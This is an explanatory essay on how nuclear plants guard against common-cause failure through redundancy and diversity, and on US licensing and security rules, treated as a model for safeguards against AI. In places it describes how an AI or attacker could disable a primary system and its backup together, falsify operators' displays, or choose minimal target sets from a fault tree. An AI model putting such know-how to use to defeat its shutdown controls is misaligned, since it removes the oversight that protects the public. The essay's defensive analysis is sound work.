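# Random and Adversarial Common-Cause Failure: What Nuclear Diversity Offers as a Safeguard Against AI

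## How nuclear plants use redundancy and diversity against common-cause failure

Nuclear power plants carry backup safety equipment, and engineers build much of it in several different ways so that one fault is unlikely to disable all of it at once. Some proposals for controlling advanced artificial intelligence (AI) borrow this approach by putting simple, separate and differently built shutdown equipment where the AI cannot alter it. But nuclear engineers developed the approach for accidental failures, such as those caused by worn parts or design mistakes. An AI, or a person using one, may act on purpose and could attack a primary system and its backup together or falsify what the operators see. How much protection redundancy and diversity would offer against such an opponent depends on how they protect against accidents and on what engineers assume when they quantify that protection.

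### From sensor to control rods

A reactor makes heat through a chain reaction in which neutrons split uranium atoms, and each split frees more neutrons. Control rods absorb neutrons, so inserting them fully into the core stops the reaction within seconds. The protection system detects dangerous conditions and either shuts down the reactor or starts safety equipment such as emergency cooling pumps. Engineers call an automatic emergency shutdown a trip, or sometimes a scram. A spurious trip is one that happens when no shutdown is needed.

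A trip begins at a sensor, which measures a physical quantity such as the pressure of the cooling water. Electronics condition the signal and pass it to logic that compares it with a limit. If the pressure crosses the limit, the logic sends a vote to trip. A voter counts the votes from several such paths and, if enough agree, opens the trip breakers. In many reactors, these switches cut the power that holds the control rods up, and the rods drop.

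One complete path from sensor through logic to actuator is a channel. Preckshot, in *Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems*, draws the boundary a little earlier, at the voter, so that engineers can test each channel from input to output. (Preckshot wrote this 1994 handbook at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC.)

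A common arrangement has four channels and needs two votes to trip the reactor, so a single failed channel can neither block a trip nor cause a spurious one. The protection has limits. Wyman and Johnson (1997), in *Defense Against Common-Mode Failures in Protection System Design*, describe an event at the South Texas plant in which a software error made one channel compute a coolant temperature of 568°F instead of the true 530°F. Technicians had already put another channel into its tripped state for maintenance, and the two together tripped the reactor. The plant had not yet started its first chain reaction, and the error was in the safe direction, but an error in the other direction would have withheld a vote that the plant needed.

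Stopping the chain reaction does not cool the fuel, because radioactive decay goes on producing heat for a long time. This is one reason why plants rely on defence in depth: successive layers of protection, all of which must fail before serious harm follows. Some layers are physical, namely the metal cladding around the fuel, the reactor's pressure vessel and the containment building. Others consist of instruments and controls, which Preckshot arranges in four "echelons":

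- The control system keeps the reactor in its normal operating range.
- The trip system stops the chain reaction if control fails.
- An actuation system starts emergency cooling and other safety equipment.
- Monitors and indicators let the operators see the plant's condition and step in by hand.

Preckshot describes the operators' layer as the slowest and most flexible, since people with enough information and time can respond to events that nobody planned for. Like the other three echelons, the operators depend on sensors for that information, and a sensor failure that disables more than one echelon is a serious safety concern.

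Layered defence came from the military, which set up multiple barriers against attack, according to *Redundancy, Diversity, Segregation and Layout of Structures, Systems and Components* (2023), a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation. Nuclear engineers adopted it to compensate for equipment failure and human error. Using it against a hostile AI would return it to something like its original purpose, but engineers have spent decades tuning it to unintentional causes of failure.

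### Redundancy, separation and diversity

Redundancy means having more channels than a function needs, so that one can fail without stopping the function. It works well against random breakdowns. Separation puts distance or barriers between the channels. For example, fire walls between a plant's emergency diesel generators keep one fire from reaching them all.

Neither measure removes a mistake that every channel contains. If two identical controllers carry the same design error, moving one to another building leaves the error in both. Wood, Korsah and colleagues (2015) point out in *Taxonomy for Common-Cause Failure Vulnerability and Mitigation* that such errors can enter at any stage of a system's life and remain undetected until operating conditions activate them.

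Engineers usually guard against common-cause failure with diversity. They build redundant channels differently, so that one cause is less likely to defeat them all. Preckshot distinguishes six kinds of diversity, and Wood and colleagues give further examples of them.

| Kind of diversity | What differs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The technical approach to the same problem | Analogue circuits in one channel, digital processing in another |
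| Equipment | The hardware or its maker | Computers with different processor architectures |
| Functional | The physical means of making the plant safe | Control rods in one system, injection of neutron-absorbing boron in another |
| Human | The people who design, build or maintain the channels | Separate crews calibrate separate channels |
| Signal | The quantity that triggers action | Neutron level in one channel, reactor pressure in another |
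| Software | The program | Two teams write two programs that decide when to trip |

These measures can provide less diversity than they appear to. Preckshot warns that computers from different makers often contain the same chips, and that two suppliers may buy the same manufacturer's circuit board and sell it under their own labels. Different designs may reuse the same elements. Programmers working from the same requirements may make similar mistakes, which experiments on diverse software examine.

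Diverse equipment can still fail together if it has a small part in common. The NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), a handbook for the agency's risk analysts, mentions a 1998 event at the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee. The plant's auxiliary feedwater pumps had two kinds of drive, electric motors and steam turbines, which is a standard example of diversity. But the packing, the material that seals a pump around its shaft, was not diverse, and it caused both kinds of pump to fail.

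The NRC's *Diversity Strategies for Nuclear Power Plant Instrumentation and Control Systems* addresses how much diversity is enough by setting out three families of acceptable combinations. The first pairs fundamentally different technologies, such as analogue and digital. The second pairs distinct digital technologies, such as a general-purpose microprocessor and a field-programmable gate array (a chip whose circuits engineers configure for one task). The third pairs different architectures within one technology, such as two unlike microprocessors. These distinctions are sensible, but they do not measure diversity. Five years later, Wood and colleagues still found no comprehensive measure that could objectively determine how much is enough, especially for software. The decision therefore relies on expert judgement, including in the formal licensing assessment, for which the NRC's *Branch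 Technical Position 7-19* (2024) gives the guidance.

### How a shared cause defeats redundancy

A common-cause failure occurs when a single cause makes two or more channels fail. Wood and colleagues identify two elements, a latent fault that several channels share and a trigger that activates the fault in all of them before anyone can make repairs. Without a trigger, a shared fault may remain harmless for decades.

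The trip breakers at the Salem plant in New Jersey show how ordinary a common-cause fault can be. A spring was supposed to open each breaker when a coil lost its voltage, but nobody lubricated the pivots in the mechanism. Wyman and Johnson report that the spring was eventually too weak to overcome the friction. Every breaker used the same mechanism, so none of them would trip on low voltage, and adding another of the same type would not have helped.

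When control rods go into a boiling water reactor, their drives push water out into a collecting volume, and water left there by poor drainage or a faulty air supply obstructs the rods. In one event, 76 of a reactor's 185 supposedly independent rods failed to insert fully. The designers had assumed that the air supply would fail completely, which would have been safe, and had not dealt adequately with a partial failure. The level monitors that should have detected the water also had shared faults.

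Redundant hardware units tend to fail at different times, even from the same cause, because they differ slightly in manufacture, surroundings and use. One relay sticks this year and another the next, which gives technicians a chance to notice the problem. They don't get that chance with identical software, because redundant computers run the same program on nearly the same inputs at nearly the same moment, and so reach a bug together. At the Turkey Point plant in Florida, redundant controllers were meant to respond when the plant needed its emergency diesel generators. Each controller also ran self-tests, which it was supposed to abandon when such a demand came. A bug prevented this, and every unit was in self-test when a demand came, though that demand was itself part of a test.

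A large enough external event can defeat all these arrangements. ONR cites the 2011 Fukushima accident as a single event that disrupted all the safety systems regardless of their diversity, layout or separation. ONR concludes from this that safety systems should not all rely on common electrical power or any other single driving mechanism.

### The beta factor

Risk analysts need to turn this into a number. The simplest tool is the beta-factor model. Let Q be the probability that a channel fails when the plant calls on it, and let β (beta) be the fraction of those failures that also takes out its twin. Each channel then has an independent failure probability of (1 − β)Q, and the pair has a shared failure probability of βQ. Both channels fail if each breaks down separately or if the shared cause strikes. To a very close approximation:

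P(both fail) = [(1 − β)Q]² + βQ

Suppose that each channel fails on 1 demand in 1,000 and that β is 0.05. The independent part is 0.00095 squared, or about 0.9 in 1,000,000. The shared part is 0.05 × 0.001, or 5 in 100,000. Together they give about 5.1 in 100,000. Had the channels been independent, the pair would have failed on 1 demand in 1,000,000. A shared fraction of only 5% thus makes the pair about 51 times less reliable than simple multiplication suggests, and the shared term accounts for some 98% of the remaining risk. (Where two diverse channels have different failure probabilities, a more general formula uses the covariance of their failures.)

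Adding identical equipment therefore reduces the risk very little. In this model, a third identical channel lowers the chance that all channels fail together from 5.1 to 5.0 in 100,000 demands, although three independent channels would fail together only once in a billion demands. Halving β, the share of failures that have a common cause, nearly halves the risk.

The result for three channels is too pessimistic because the beta-factor model assumes that every common-cause failure disables the whole group. Real events often disable only two of the three, so analysts have mostly moved to more detailed models. The NRC uses the alpha-factor model, in which α₂ is the fraction of failure events that disable exactly two members of a group, α₃ is the fraction that disable exactly three, and so on. For a pair, α₂ corresponds to β.

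Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) also expects a limit on the reliability that an operator may claim for any single system, however much redundancy or diversity it contains. The limit is typically between 1 failure in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. An operator who needs higher reliability should consider adding a second, diverse system.

### Where the values come from

Analysts estimate β by counting past failures, because it cannot be determined from design drawings. Idaho National Laboratory maintains a database of these failures for the NRC, drawing on plants' event reports and the industry's equipment records. An event qualifies when two or more components in the same system at one plant fail or degrade within a limited time from the same cause.

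Ma and Kvarfordt (2022), in *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update*, put the general shared fraction for a pair of components at about 0.02, based on US operating experience from 1997 to 2015. The earlier figure, from 1991 to 2005, was 0.04. Values for particular equipment vary a good deal:

- For motor-driven pumps that fail to start, the fraction is about 0.011. The evidence from 2006 to 2020 consists of four common-cause events and about 340 independent failures, which the analysts combine with the general figure.
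- For the travelling screens that keep debris out of cooling water, it reaches about 0.15 under extreme environmental conditions.

The 0.05 used in the worked example is therefore higher than the American average, but well within the range. With the general values for groups of two and three, and the same failure rate of 1 in 1,000, a pair fails on about 21 demands in 1,000,000 and a group of three on about 4.7. Adding the third component reduces the failure rate by a factor of between four and five, compared with a factor of 1,000 if failures were independent.

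These figures mostly describe components such as pumps and valves. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that recorded common-cause events fell from 32.8 a year in 1997–2001 to 3.3 a year in 2017–2020. The decline is good for the plants, but it leaves less data for the estimates, and statisticians may need a new method. For digital control systems, the laboratory is still exploring whether operating experience can support estimates at all.

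Ma and colleagues list no cause code for sabotage. Analysts give each event in the record a single code, as EPRI (2026), the American power industry's research institute, notes. The codes fall into five groups: component, design, environment, human and other. The human group covers accidental actions, inadequate maintenance, departures from procedure and inadequate procedures, so a deliberate attack would presumably be coded as "other".

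A missing code would be easy to add. The harder problem is that β is a frequency, and past frequencies predict future ones only if the causes keep operating in roughly the same way. Corrosion does, and it works the same way whether β is estimated at 0.02 or 0.15. But an adversary can read the published tables, learn which components tend to fail together, and attack those first.

The NRC's handbook acknowledges a milder version of this difficulty among accidents. Its cause-specific estimates rest on observed failures, so they can understate the danger of a design flaw that has rarely occurred but would almost certainly disable every channel. A deliberate attack on two channels is an extreme case of the same problem. Analysts call a shared failure rare partly because a common fault and a suitable trigger seldom coincide by chance. Someone who plants the fault or times the trigger doesn't have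 to rely on that coincidence. An adversarial common cause is a common-cause failure that someone brings about on purpose, by choosing what the channels share or by striking them together. The accident record can still help a defender find things that channels have turned out to share, but it offers no basis for estimating the probability that an adversary will exploit them.

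## The US licensing rule on digital common-cause failure, and why attacks fall under other rules

US reviewers can judge a digital protection system without a value for β. They assume that the shared failure has already happened and check whether the plant would cope. This method looks promising against an adversary because it doesn't require an estimate of how likely the failure is, but the NRC applies it only to design mistakes. Separate security rules cover deliberate attacks on the same equipment, and a weakness that matters to both safety and security can end up being addressed under neither set of rules.

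### How a diversity assessment works

The NRC sets out the exercise in Branch Technical Position 7-19, whose ninth revision dates from May 2024. The document guides the agency's own reviewers and does not bind applicants, who may show in another way that they meet the regulations. In 1969 the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, had already asked reactor manufacturers to look for failures that could disable redundant safety equipment together. One of the general design criteria requires designers to use diversity "to the extent practical".

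An operator who wants to replace an analogue protection system with a digital one submits a defence-in-depth and diversity assessment. It goes roughly as follows:

1. The analysts grade the system by its importance to safety. A trip system gets the full treatment. A chiller for the control room needs much less, because the operators have other ways to control the temperature and can shut the plant down if they must. A minor system that connects to a more important one takes the higher grade.
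2. They divide the equipment into blocks, such as a computer, a network or a piece of software, whose internal failures they can credibly expect to stay inside. If several functions use the same software block, the analysts assume that all of them can fail together.
3. They try to rule the shared failure out. They can do so if the system already contains enough diversity, or if tests have covered every combination and sequence of inputs and every path through the logic, which is realistic only for simple devices.
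4. For each failure that remains, they go through the events in the plant's accident analysis, one at a time, and suppose that the digital system fails during each.
5. They show that a diverse means would cope, or that the consequences would be acceptable without one.

When analyzing a loss of outside power at a plant whose four digital trip channels run the same program, analysts assume that a bug in the program keeps all four channels from voting to trip. Their other assumptions may be realistic, or "best-estimate": they can use realistic power levels, temperatures and pressures instead of deliberately pessimistic ones, count on any equipment the bug does not affect, and leave out a second accident. If the plant already has a separate system for when the normal trip fails, that system can serve as the diverse means, as long as it responds to the same event and does not share the bug. For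 a foreseeable disturbance like this one, the calculated release of radiation must not exceed 10% of the regulatory dose guideline, and the reactor's cooling circuit must stay intact. For rarer accidents, the release limit is the full guideline value.

The diverse means need not meet the standards for safety equipment, as long as it is good enough for the job. A manual control also qualifies if the operators have time to act and a human-factors study shows that they can do so dependably. Its signal should connect to the plant's equipment downstream of whatever might fail. For the most important safety functions, the NRC also expects the main control room to have displays and manual controls that are independent of the digital system and different from it.

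These controls do not have to be hardwired. In 1993 the agency's staff wanted to require hardwiring, but the commissioners who head the agency found this too prescriptive and kept it only as general guidance. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, describes this in comments included in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Response to Public Comments on Draft Standard Review Plan*. A second computer with different software may protect against a software bug as well as a relay does, but it may not protect as well against somebody who can rewrite software.

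The NRC has a method for scoring diversity but warns its reviewers not to rely on the score alone, because nobody has benchmarked the method.

### A definition that leaves out attackers

In the NRC's guidance, the term common-cause failure "always refers to CCF due to a latent design defect" in active hardware, software or software-based logic. Such a defect is unintentional, so the definition excludes failures caused by someone who plants a fault on purpose or alters working software after installation, even if the effect on the channels is identical.

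The NRC also classes these failures as beyond the design basis, which is the set of failures and accidents that a plant must withstand under conservative assumptions. The design basis includes single random failures because they are likely to happen during the plant's life. Events beyond it are possible, but the designers did not fully consider them because they seemed too unlikely. Because of this classification, which dates from 1993, applicants may use realistic assumptions. The NRC also concedes that traditional design analysis cannot predict how likely a digital common-cause failure is, which is in some tension with judging it too unlikely for the design basis. For accidents, this tension seems tolerable, since the applicant still has to deal with the consequences.

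The simplifying assumptions cause problems when the failure comes from an attack. Reviewers may assume that blocks which differ from the failed one work as designed, including those needed to respond to the failure. That is reasonable for a bug, which has no way to target a different program, but an adversary can attack those blocks too. An adversary is also not limited to one event at a time, and could both cut the outside power and disable the trip system.

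Parts of the assessment would still help against an attack. Diverse parts of a system must not share power supplies, memory or communication modules whose loss would endanger the plant, or engineering or maintenance tools whose failure could affect them all. Reviewers should also consider an emergency cooling system that starts only partly while the displays show a proper start, because operators may take longer to resolve this than a complete failure. An attacker who falsified the displays would be trying to produce much the same situation. So analysts already do some of the analysis a defender would want, but only for accidental causes.

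### Risk estimates in place of a backup

Under the 1993 policy, an applicant had to provide a diverse means whenever a shared failure could disable a safety function. The agency's staff asked the commissioners for an alternative in *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures in Digital Instrumentation*, a paper by its executive director for operations (Dorman, 2022). The staff argued that digital design and risk analysis had matured, so applicants should be able to use risk assessments to show that a plant could do without any diverse automatic system.

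The commissioners agreed in May 2023, in memorandum SRM-SECY-22-0076, but went further than their staff on one point. NEI had wanted risk arguments to apply to the control-room displays and manual controls as well. Dorman thought this impractical, because operators need those displays and controls to take over by hand when the digital system fails. The commissioners nevertheless let applicants propose a different approach if the plant's design offers a comparable level of safety.

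An applicant who takes the risk-based route calculates how much the shared failure would add to the yearly frequency of core damage. The NRC treats the failure as not significant if it adds less than 1 in 1,000,000 a year, and less than 1 in 10,000,000 for a large early release of radioactivity. Ordinary design and verification are then sufficient. In simplified form:

added risk = f × P(shared failure) × P(everything else fails)

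Here f is the yearly frequency of events that call for the digital system. The usual calculation sets P(shared failure) to 1 because, as Dorman explained, there was too little experience with digital systems to quantify that probability with confidence. For the same reason, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused NEI's request to use best-estimate values, although reviewers may accept a conservative value below 1 with enough justification.

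Suppose such an event happens once in 100 years and everything else fails 1 time in 20,000. The added risk is 0.01 × 1 × 0.00005, or 5 in 10,000,000 a year. This is half the threshold, so the applicant may be able to leave out the diverse automatic backup.

Setting the probability to 1 is cautious enough to cover an attacker who disables the digital system and then waits for an accident, because the calculation already assumes that system fails, but it does not cover one who also causes the event and disables everything else. The two small numbers in the calculation are based on accidents, and such an attacker would push both towards 1. Core damage would then be about as frequent as successful attacks. To keep it below the threshold, attacks would have to succeed less than once in a million years of reactor operation, a rate the accident record cannot support.

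NEI pointed out that, even for accidents, most risk models leave out common-cause failures that cross from one system to another. The NRC agreed that the relevant modelling standard does not require them at the level NEI had cited, although it does require a reasonably complete treatment of dependencies. The agency required applicants only to account for a digital system that combines the functions of several older ones. A deliberate attack on a primary system and a separate backup is also a failure across systems, but the two share no digital equipment that would lead an analyst to consider them failing together.

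Dorman's paper does not discuss attackers. Its policy is defensible for accidents, since a backup that barely changes the risk may not be worth its cost and complexity. But a diverse automatic backup may also hinder an attacker, and a model that covers only accidental causes omits this benefit. If an applicant removed the backup, the calculated risk from attack would remain zero.

### Where the attacks go

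A separate rule, 10 CFR 73.54, requires operators to protect the computers and networks that serve safety, security and emergency preparedness from cyberattacks. This protection must cover attacks up to and including the design basis threat, the attacker that a nuclear plant must be able to stop. The NRC approves guidance with detailed lists of security controls, and operators choose which guidance to follow.

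A second rule, 10 CFR 73.58, covers how safety and security affect each other. Before operators change the plant or its security arrangements, they must check that the change will not harm safety or security. For instance, a new fence must not block the route to an emergency pump. The rule prevents conflicts between the two programmes, but it does not require anyone to analyse them as a single defence.

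Under Regulatory Guide 1.152, which covers programmable devices in safety systems, safety reviewers look at security features only to make sure that these do not degrade the system's reliability or its safety functions. If a controller gains a password check, for example, the safety reviewer asks whether the check could delay a trip, while the security programme covers whether it would keep an intruder out. The NRC adds that applicants who consider such features should also make sure that safety systems have no electronic path for unauthorised access, and it would accept a hardware one-way link for this purpose.

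The cyber rule is meant to keep attackers away from the digital system, while the diversity assessment examines whether the plant would survive that system's failure. A plant can satisfy both without anyone asking whether it would survive an attacker who reached both the system and its backup. Target sets, the minimum combinations of equipment and operator actions whose loss would probably damage the fuel, come closest to addressing this, but they are part of the security programme.

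### Should safety and security be separate?

There are good reasons for the division. A diversity assessment already needs instrumentation engineers, reactor specialists, human-factors experts and risk analysts, and few of them know how intruders work. Secrecy is another reason, because the NRC publishes its diversity guidance and answers comments on it line by line, whereas operators may currently store the more sensitive security information only on stand-alone computers. If reviewers merged the two subjects, much of the safety case might no longer be public, and outside critics would find fewer mistakes in it.

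The definition also gives engineers a test they can finish. They choose a block, assume it fails, and calculate the dose. An attacker can combine failures without any obvious limit, so no applicant could show that a plant would survive every combination. To assess an attack, the reviewer would first have to decide what the attacker could alter.

The drawback of separate rules is that nobody may be responsible for preventing an attack that exploits a safety weakness. For example, safety assessors may find a flaw in two systems, accept it because the added risk is below the threshold, and close the file. Security staff may protect each system adequately by their own standards without learning that one piece of altered software would defeat both. Conversely, they may accept some remaining cyber risk to a maintenance tool without knowing that the diversity assessment relied on that tool being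 sound.

Expertise and secrecy are reasons to have separate teams, but the teams could still use the same assumptions. Security analysts could give the safety reviewers a list of equipment that one attacker might disable together, without revealing how. The safety reviewers could then run their usual calculation assuming all of it has failed. The need for a clear test is a harder objection to answer, because someone would have to justify what is on the list. But the NRC already defines an attacker for the cyber rule, and it could start from that definition.

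### The Nuclear Energy Agency's broader definition

The Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), an intergovernmental body of countries with nuclear programmes, is working towards a common position for regulators. Its framework, which Garcia described in 2025 in *Nuclear Energy Agency’s Consensus Position on the Common Cause Failure*, includes attacks among the causes of common-cause failure, unlike the American definition. Garcia works at the NRC and leads the NEA's task group, so this alternative comes partly from inside the American regulator.

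The framework covers shared causes beyond design defects. Its examples include cyber threats and vulnerabilities, shared software faults, environmental stress, failures in supporting systems such as ventilation, corrupted data that spreads between channels, and poor maintenance. Designers should address cyber threats as a possible source of common-cause failure throughout a system's life because the threats keep changing.

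According to Garcia, security staff who accept some remaining cyber risk should also document it and show that it does not undermine the conclusions of the common-cause analysis. The American arrangement lacks this link between security and safety work. Under Garcia's approach, the safety analysts in the maintenance tool example would have to be told about the accepted risk and check whether their backup still counted as independent.

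This is a modest improvement. The framework is not legally binding. It recommends diversity as the main defence against systematic faults, but does not say that diversity works equally well against attackers. It also does not recommend that analysts assume a single attacker has disabled both the primary system and its diverse backup. It may be more useful here for its suggestion that designers need not address common-cause failure in the control equipment, and may do better to rely on inherent or passive features of the reactor.

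Other international guidance is mostly about coordinating safety and security. The International Atomic Energy Agency's design requirements call for safety and security measures that do not compromise one another, much like the American interface rule. The NEA has a companion position on how cyber security features affect digital safety systems. A plant needs to check both that these measures do not interfere with each other and that they would withstand the same attack, but the first is a lower standard.

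### What the NRC is changing

In May 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to rewrite its regulations wholesale. The NRC proposed the security part in June 2026 as *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026). The proposed rule would replace 10 CFR 73.58 with a shorter, performance-based duty elsewhere in the security regulations and move the detail into guidance. Operators would still have to evaluate and manage changes so that safety and security do not harm each other.

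The NRC would keep the cyber rule but amend it. Applicants for new reactors could choose between it and a newer rule that grades protection by the consequences of an attack. The NRC would also cut about 19% of the controls in its main cyber guidance, arguing that they concern general good practice more than safety and security. Operators would no longer have to make separate notifications of cyber events, and none has ever made one. They would instead report a cyber event under the safety or security rules, depending on which function it affected.

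One proposal would instead require applicants to consider safety and security together during design, so that the design itself resolves security problems where possible. This requirement already applies to reactors that use Part 53, a licensing framework for advanced designs that the NRC completed in March 2026. The proposal would extend it to new applications under the older frameworks. Existing plants, which engineers designed without accounting for security, could keep their present arrangements.

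The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) estimates that the whole package would save $561 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years, almost all of it for the industry. The NRC's chairman, Ho K. Nieh, defended the changes in *NRC Proposes Major Modernization of Nuclear Security Requirements*, arguing that the existing rules reflect past threats and technologies. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, objected in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) that the aim was simply to save reactor owners money and that the rule would let them dramatically weaken their defences.

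The security rule was apparently still a proposal in late October 2026. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) described a different measure, on the use of government test data, as the first major change to reactor regulations that the NRC had finalised under the order. The agency has also proposed wider licensing changes, including a July package in which Power Magazine counted 17 measures. The package includes more risk-informed alternatives to fixed requirements. The commissioners moved in the same direction on digital backups in 2023.

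The June proposal does not change the definition in Branch Technical Position 7-19. A designer could therefore consider safety and security together, as the new rule would require, and still submit a diversity assessment in which the backup always works.

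## The design basis threat: the attacker nuclear plants must be able to stop

The design basis threat sets out the training, equipment and inside help of the attacker that a nuclear plant's operator must be able to stop. Safety reviewers could borrow it if they wanted to take account of attacks. It has been part of the American rules since 1979, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions About NRC's Design Basis Threat Final Rule*, and the agency reviews it regularly. Security analysts use it together with target sets, so they already study how an attacker could cause failures by striking several safeguards together, but only an attacker whose abilities stay within fixed limits.

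### The attacker in 10 CFR 73.1

The public description is in *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope*, in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. For sabotage that could expose the public to radiation, it lists these threats:

- An external assault by force, stealth or deception. The attackers may form one group or several, and may enter at one point or many. They have military training and are willing to die. They know enough to find the equipment they need, and they bring automatic weapons, explosives and vehicles.
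- An internal threat.
- A vehicle bomb that arrives by land or water, perhaps together with an assault.
- A cyber attack.

In nuclear security, an insider is someone who could use authorised access to a plant, its systems or its sensitive information to do harm or to help others do it. The external attackers may have an insider's help. An active insider might let them in, disable alarms or join the fighting, while a passive insider only supplies information.

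The public text doesn't give the number of attackers or insiders or the size of the bomb, because the NRC keeps those details secret. It describes the assault at some length, but describes the digital threat only as "a cyber attack". It doesn't include aircraft among the threats. The NRC separately requires operators to plan for losing large areas of a plant to explosions or fire, a rule it introduced in *Power Reactor Security Requirements* (2009).

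The NRC has described the design basis threat as the largest attack that a private guard force can reasonably be expected to defeat, so it is partly a decision about how much protection a company should provide. In 2005 Congress listed twelve factors that the agency had to consider when it revised the threat, including suicide attacks and help from several employees at once. Among other changes, the 2007 revision assumed that attackers were better able to work in more than one team and enter at several points, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* (2012).

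### Enemies of the United States

A 1967 rule limits the operator's task further. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *§ 50.13 Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* exempts applicants for a reactor licence from providing design features or other measures specifically to protect against attacks by "an enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or other person". In practice, the operator must be able to stop a truck bomb of the assumed size, and the armed forces are responsible for stopping a foreign missile.

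The exemption makes sense for missiles, since a power company cannot run its own air defences, but it is harder to apply to software. It depends on who the attacker is, whereas the design basis threat depends mainly on what the attacker can do, and an operator under cyber attack may not know whether criminals or a foreign government are responsible. The military can try to intercept a missile before it reaches the plant, but altered software may arrive through a supplier or on a maintenance computer, and government agencies can do little at that point except warn the operator. It is also unclear whether the exemption would cover an AI that attacked on its own initiative, because it is neither a foreign government nor clearly a "person".

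International Atomic Energy Agency guidance makes each state responsible for assessing the threat and deciding what operators must defend against. States differ in who provides the protection. Private guards protect American plants, while in Britain an armed police force, the Civil Nuclear Constabulary, protects the more sensitive civil sites, largely at the operators' expense. The British government also supplies the planning assumptions about attackers' capabilities. Having a state police force makes it easier to plan for an assault too strong for private guards. The police help much less against a cyber attack, and British operators, like American ones, have to secure their own computers.

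### From fault trees to target sets

The NRC does not publish its detailed method for finding target sets. In *Target set Identification and Development for Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), it announced revised guidance on which equipment and operator actions analysts should count, but it gives that guidance only to people with an established need to know. The general technique is public. Safety analysts draw fault trees to show how combinations of failures lead to fuel damage. Security analysts can find target sets by searching the same trees for the smallest combinations sufficient to cause that damage.

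This example uses a much simplified plant that has shut down and needs to cool its fuel. An electric pump and a steam-driven pump draw water from the same tank, and either is enough. The electric pump runs on outside power or, if that fails, on a diesel generator. If neither pump can deliver water, the operators can connect a portable pump that draws from a separate pond. The probabilities here are invented.

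| Symbol | Failure | Chance of failure when needed |
|---|---|---|
| H | Operators do not get the portable pump working | 1 in 10 |
| T | Water tank | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| S | Steam-driven pump | 1 in 100 |
| E | Electric pump | 1 in 1,000 |
| G | Outside power | 1 in 100 |
| D | Diesel generator | 1 in 100 |

The fuel overheats if the portable pump is unavailable and the installed pumps deliver no water:

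damage = H and [T or (S and (E or (G and D)))]

Multiplying out the brackets gives three minimal combinations. If any one member of a combination survives, that combination no longer causes damage. Assuming that the failures are independent, their probabilities are:

- H and T: 0.1 × 0.000001, or 1 in 10,000,000
- H, S and E: 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.001, or 1 in 1,000,000
- H, S, G and D: 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000,000

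A safety analyst would focus on the failure of both installed pumps, which is ten times as likely as either of the other combinations. A security analyst would probably start with the tank, because that attack has only two parts. The tank's excellent reliability does not matter if someone intends to damage it.

The list also shows what to guard. The defenders need to keep at least one item in every combination working, so they do not have to defend all six equally. They could protect the tank and the steam-driven pump, or make sure that the operators can always connect the portable pump.

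The physical protection rules build on this kind of analysis. *§ 73.55 Requirements for physical protection of licensed activities*, in the eCFR, normally requires vital equipment to be in a vital area inside a larger protected area, so that anyone reaching it must pass at least two physical barriers. The control room, the spent fuel pool and the central alarm station always count as vital areas. If part of a target set lies outside the protected and vital areas, the operator must identify it and account for it in the defensive strategy. The operator must also check whether changes to the equipment alter the target sets.

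*Security Requirements at Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), a newer set of rules in the eCFR, makes more of the method public. Advanced plants licensed under Part 53 may choose to follow it. Their analysts cannot assume that the guards will succeed, but they may count any delay the guards cause. They may count an operator action only if there is enough time for it, the attackers cannot interfere, and the equipment, procedures and training are in place. If the imaginary plant could not meet these conditions for its portable pump, the analysts would have to strike out H, and the tank would then be a target set by itself.

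This is already an analysis of adversarial common-cause failure, because the analysts assume that an attacker will choose what to disable and do not dismiss a combination just because it would rarely occur by accident. Similarly, the 2009 rule requires that no single act within the design basis threat be able to disable the key functions of both of a plant's alarm stations. The guidance on digital diversity contains no such requirement for a trip system and its backup.

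### Cyber attacks and insiders

Operators must consider cyber attacks when they identify target sets, but a fault tree drawn for pumps and generators may not show what an attacker could do through software. Suppose that one digital controller starts both installed pumps, and let K stand for its loss or alteration. K stops both pumps, so H and K together form a new target set. If the controller also supplies the displays that tell operators whether water is flowing, an attacker could use it to hide the loss of flow until it was too late, and K alone would then be a target set.

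The two pumps are as diverse as before, one electric and one driven by steam, but the attacker defeats both through something the original tree left out. K could equally be an engineering workstation (a computer used to program and configure industrial controllers) that serves two controllers of different makes. Analysts will find such a target set only if they trace the tools and data that the channels share. The rules require them to consider cyber attacks but do not publicly specify how far they must trace.

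Insiders may already have permission to enter the areas that the barriers protect, so operators run insider mitigation programmes that combine background checks, drug and alcohol testing, cyber security and physical controls. These programmes must monitor whether people remain trustworthy and reduce the harm that an insider could do. If there is a specific credible threat, an operator must also ensure that nobody is alone in a vital area. This two-person rule helps against a single saboteur but not against two working together.

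The public rules do not specify how many cooperating insiders a plant must be able to stop. Congress told the NRC to consider several insiders, but § 73.1 mentions only "knowledgeable inside assistance" and "an internal threat". The secret details may specify the number, but the public cannot tell whether the threat includes, say, a control engineer and a security officer who agree to disable a system and its alarm.

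### Why limit the attacker?

Defining the attacker limits the scope of security work, just as the narrow definition of common-cause failure limits the scope of safety reviews. Operators know what to build, inspectors know what to check, and it becomes possible to test the defenses.

In force-on-force inspections, a mock attacking team tries to get into a plant and simulate the destruction of a target set. The Congressional Research Service counted 136 of these inspections from the start of the programme through 2010, typically with three mock attacks each. The attackers succeeded in simulating the destruction of a complete target set in ten attacks, or about 1 in 40. These results measure how often a deliberate attack on several safeguards works, which the accident record cannot do. But the attacks were simulated and stayed within the design basis threat, so the figure does not estimate how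 often real attacks will occur or how a plant would fare against a stronger attacker.

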